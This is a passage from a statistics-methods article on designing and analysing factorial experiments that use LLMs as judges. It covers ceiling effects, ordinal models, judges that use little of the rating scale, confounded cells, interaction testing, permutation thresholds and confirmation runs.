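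Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a ceiling could explain their result, since a judge that starts near 5 has more room to move down than up. They kept the 60 combinations of judge and text whose average rating without an earlier score was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The earlier score lowered ratings in 50 of them, by an average of 0.227 points (95% confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343), so the ceiling can't fully explain the result. They also tested whether the shift depended on distance from the ceiling, but after adjusting for judge and type of task, the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

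Another check is a Tobit model, which treats a recorded 5 as "5 or more" and estimates the effect on the underlying impression. *The As-If Machine* (2026) compares it with ordinary regression in two studies of people's attitudes to policy risks. In the first study, there was no sign in the Tobit estimates that a ceiling had hidden an effect. In the second, the treatment raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The method assumes that impressions beyond the limit, which nobody can observe, follow a particular distribution.

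For ratings with few levels, a many-facet Rasch model is a good alternative. It combines the answer's quality, the criterion's difficulty, the judge's severity and a threshold for each score additively on the log-odds scale. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it over averaging and warns that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced can reverse an estimated effect, an error that more data won't fix.

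The fitted thresholds also show whether the scale works. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine LLMs rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, the thresholds were in the wrong order, so a higher answer didn't consistently require a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well with one another about violence (0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). So agreement between judges isn't enough to justify treating their scores as measurements.

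Splitting the scale into "high" and "low" doesn't solve the problem, because each cut-off estimates only one of several possible effects (*Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, 2020). Two safeguards might interact when the outcome is the share of scores that are 5, but not when it is the share that are 4 or 5, so a team should look at every cut-off.

A safeguard could also stretch or compress the rating scale. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* checked this with answers known to be right or wrong. Judges rated the right answers 3.91 on average and the wrong ones 2.32, a separation of 1.59 points. When the judges also received the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the separation grew to 3.30. A safeguard that changed the scale this much would double the apparent effect of every other safeguard, creating interactions with all of them. The team can detect this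 with the clearly unequal pairs used to test accuracy if it also records the separation in each cell.

### Judges that barely use the scale

A related problem produced the apparent self-preference that Chae and colleagues found in LLM judges. The effect disappeared without the two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. Yet neither judge clearly favoured its own work in the raw ratings. On average, Llama 4 Maverick rated its own selections 0.04 points higher than others', and Mistral Large 3 rated its own 0.08 points lower.

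In an invented example, candidate C's answers are worse than the others, but judge C gives every answer a 6. Such a judge can make the additive model's results misleading even though no judge favours itself.

| Invented mean score | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the model, every judge marks candidate C down by the same amount. Judge C doesn't, so its score for its own answers is 0.89 points higher than predicted, which counts as self-preference. Judges A and B also appear to favour themselves, by 0.22 points each. Removing judge C eliminates all the apparent self-preference.

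Something similar probably happened in the real data, though that would require the two judges' own selections to be weaker than average. The false effect also wasn't uniform. On originality, the estimate was slightly negative with all ten judges (−0.144) and stayed negative without those two (−0.133).

In a factorial experiment, a safeguard can change how much of the scale a judge uses, which can make self-preference seem to appear or disappear with the safeguard. The team should set a minimum spread of scores before the experiment and apply it in the bare pipeline, because dropping a judge from only some cells would change the panel between cells.

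### Cells with different contents

An interaction can also arise because the cells contain different material. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rate job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, then reworded the instructions for a subset. The rewording seemed to bias the models against applicants with Black names, with a raw effect of −0.32 points on a five-point scale.

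But the names in the subset were attached to different applications. At baseline, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those in the comparison group averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the effect was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to +0.06) for one rewording and −0.02 for the other. They then reassigned the applications so that each one appeared equally often in every group, and again found no effect.

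Failed calls can create a false interaction even if every cell starts with the same questions. Kapetanovic and colleagues lost 27.4% of complete sets of verdicts for Llama 3.2 3B and none for GPT-4.1. If a judge fails mostly on hard questions with long instructions, the cells with those instructions will be left with easier questions. The team should repeat the analysis using only questions with valid verdicts in every cell, and report each cell's failure rate.

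Self-exclusion drops each judge's score for its own model, so each judge's model is scored by a different panel, a problem that *CompanionBench* (2026) also describes. Suppose three judges give every answer 8 and the fourth gives every answer 6. Self-exclusion raises the average score of the fourth judge's own model from 7.5 to 8 and lowers the other three models' averages to 7.33. If judge instructions made all four judges score 7, self-exclusion would change nothing. The analysis would then show an interaction between instructions and self-exclusion even though no judge favoured its own model.

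*CompanionBench* avoids this by fitting quality and severity together and keeping every vote, which dilutes self-preference but doesn't remove it. Using win rates or ranks is simpler.

The reference scores need the same check. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that a scorer's overall accuracy can mislead when its error rate differs between conditions. A reference judge that makes random mistakes equally often in every cell mostly shrinks the estimated effects towards zero, but one that misjudges rewritten text more often can shift an estimate in either direction.

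### Dropping interactions after testing them

Analysts often make the mistake Neyman described, dropping interactions that aren't significant and then reading each main effect as the effect of that safeguard alone. In the first invented example, masking has a main effect of −2, its interaction with rewriting is +1, and its effect alone is −3. Suppose both estimates have a standard error of 0.5. The interaction will then fail to reach significance 48% of the time. When that happens and the analyst reports the main effect as the effect of masking alone, its 95% interval contains the true value of −3 only 48% of the time.

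Keeping the interaction gives an estimate centred on −3 with a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. The interval is wider, but it contains the true effect 95% of the time.

In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, the economists Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich reviewed 27 factorial experiments from leading economics journals and found that 19 had left out the interactions. When they put the interactions back, more than half of the results lost significance. Some of those results may still be true, since the fuller model is less precise, but the published intervals were too narrow as estimates of what each treatment does alone.

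A non-significant interaction doesn't prove that there is no interaction. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether its scoring had drifted differently between conditions. Even with 31,980 judgments, it interprets the result (p = 0.122) as limited evidence for a difference and doesn't rule one out.

Before calling an interaction negligible, a team should name the largest effect it would ignore and show that the whole interval around the estimate falls within that limit. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for a ranking penalty against Black applicants. The largest penalty in an earlier study was 0.067 places, and their data ruled out a penalty above 0.052 in hiring. Their data on lending and medical triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067.

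### Testing many effects

Four safeguards have eleven interactions. If none is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one has p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%. Testing the interactions separately for each of four judges raises this chance to about 90%.

A permutation test can set a stricter threshold without complicated assumptions:

1. Estimate all eleven interactions separately for each question.
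2. For each question, toss a coin and on heads reverse the signs of all eleven estimates.
3. Average over the questions, divide each interaction by its standard error, and record the largest result, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. An interaction in the real data counts only if it exceeds 95% of the recorded values.

Reversing signs removes any consistent interaction but keeps the noise and the correlations between estimates. Main effects don't affect this test, but shuffling the safeguard labels would remove them too, which can lead to false interactions. When Rahul and colleagues tested for interactions by shuffling identity labels, a common rule that compares each combination with its separate parts flagged 66.1 false interactions per dataset.

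Sunkavalli used a permutation threshold to test whether adjusting for severity changed the ranking of judges. The largest reversal among 66 pairs was 0.029, below the threshold of 0.107, so chance could explain it.

The team should also check that its analysis can detect an interaction of the size it cares about, by adding one of that size to the data. Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences in their rankings and estimated a difference of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08. The interval for the smaller estimate included zero, so their analysis could easily have missed a difference that small.

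### A written plan and a confirmation run

Many of these choices could change the result, so the team should write them down before it collects any verdicts. The plan should name the model whose inflation counts, the main scale, the one or two interactions that would change the choice of pipeline, the effect size considered too small to matter, and the rules for excluding judges and failed calls. The team can still report any other analysis as exploratory.

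Planning an analysis in advance doesn't correct for a poor comparison. Sunkavalli's registered test suggested that an overall impression affects LLM judges' separate scores at least as much as it affects trained people's, but the two groups scored different essays using different scoring systems. A later check that used the same scoring system for both found no credible evidence that the LLM judges were affected more.

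A surprising interaction needs a second run on new questions, because picking out interactions that reached significance makes their first estimates too large. If the true interaction is 1 point and the standard error is 1 point, only estimates of about 2 points or more reach significance, and those average about 2.5 points. The team should therefore plan the second run around an effect smaller than the first estimate.

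The second run can be much simpler. To confirm an interaction between rewriting and self-exclusion, the team can fix masking and judge instructions at the settings it will use, then collect verdicts with rewriting on and off. Counting those verdicts with and without self-votes gives all four cells. The prediction should include the interaction's direction as well as its size, because Rahul and colleagues found that when they reworded the prompt, the same identities tended to interact, but the direction depended on the wording.

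Judges can change between runs. All five model updates that Sunkavalli tested changed how severely the judge scored, by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and a provider withdrew one judge halfway through the study. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that LLMs accessed through shared online services failed a preregistered reliability test.

The team should therefore judge some of the old questions again alongside the new ones. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 repeated essays were enough to detect four of the five updates. If the interaction no longer appears on the old questions, then probably either the judges have changed or the first result was noise in their verdicts. If it is missing only on the new questions, it may depend on the old ones.
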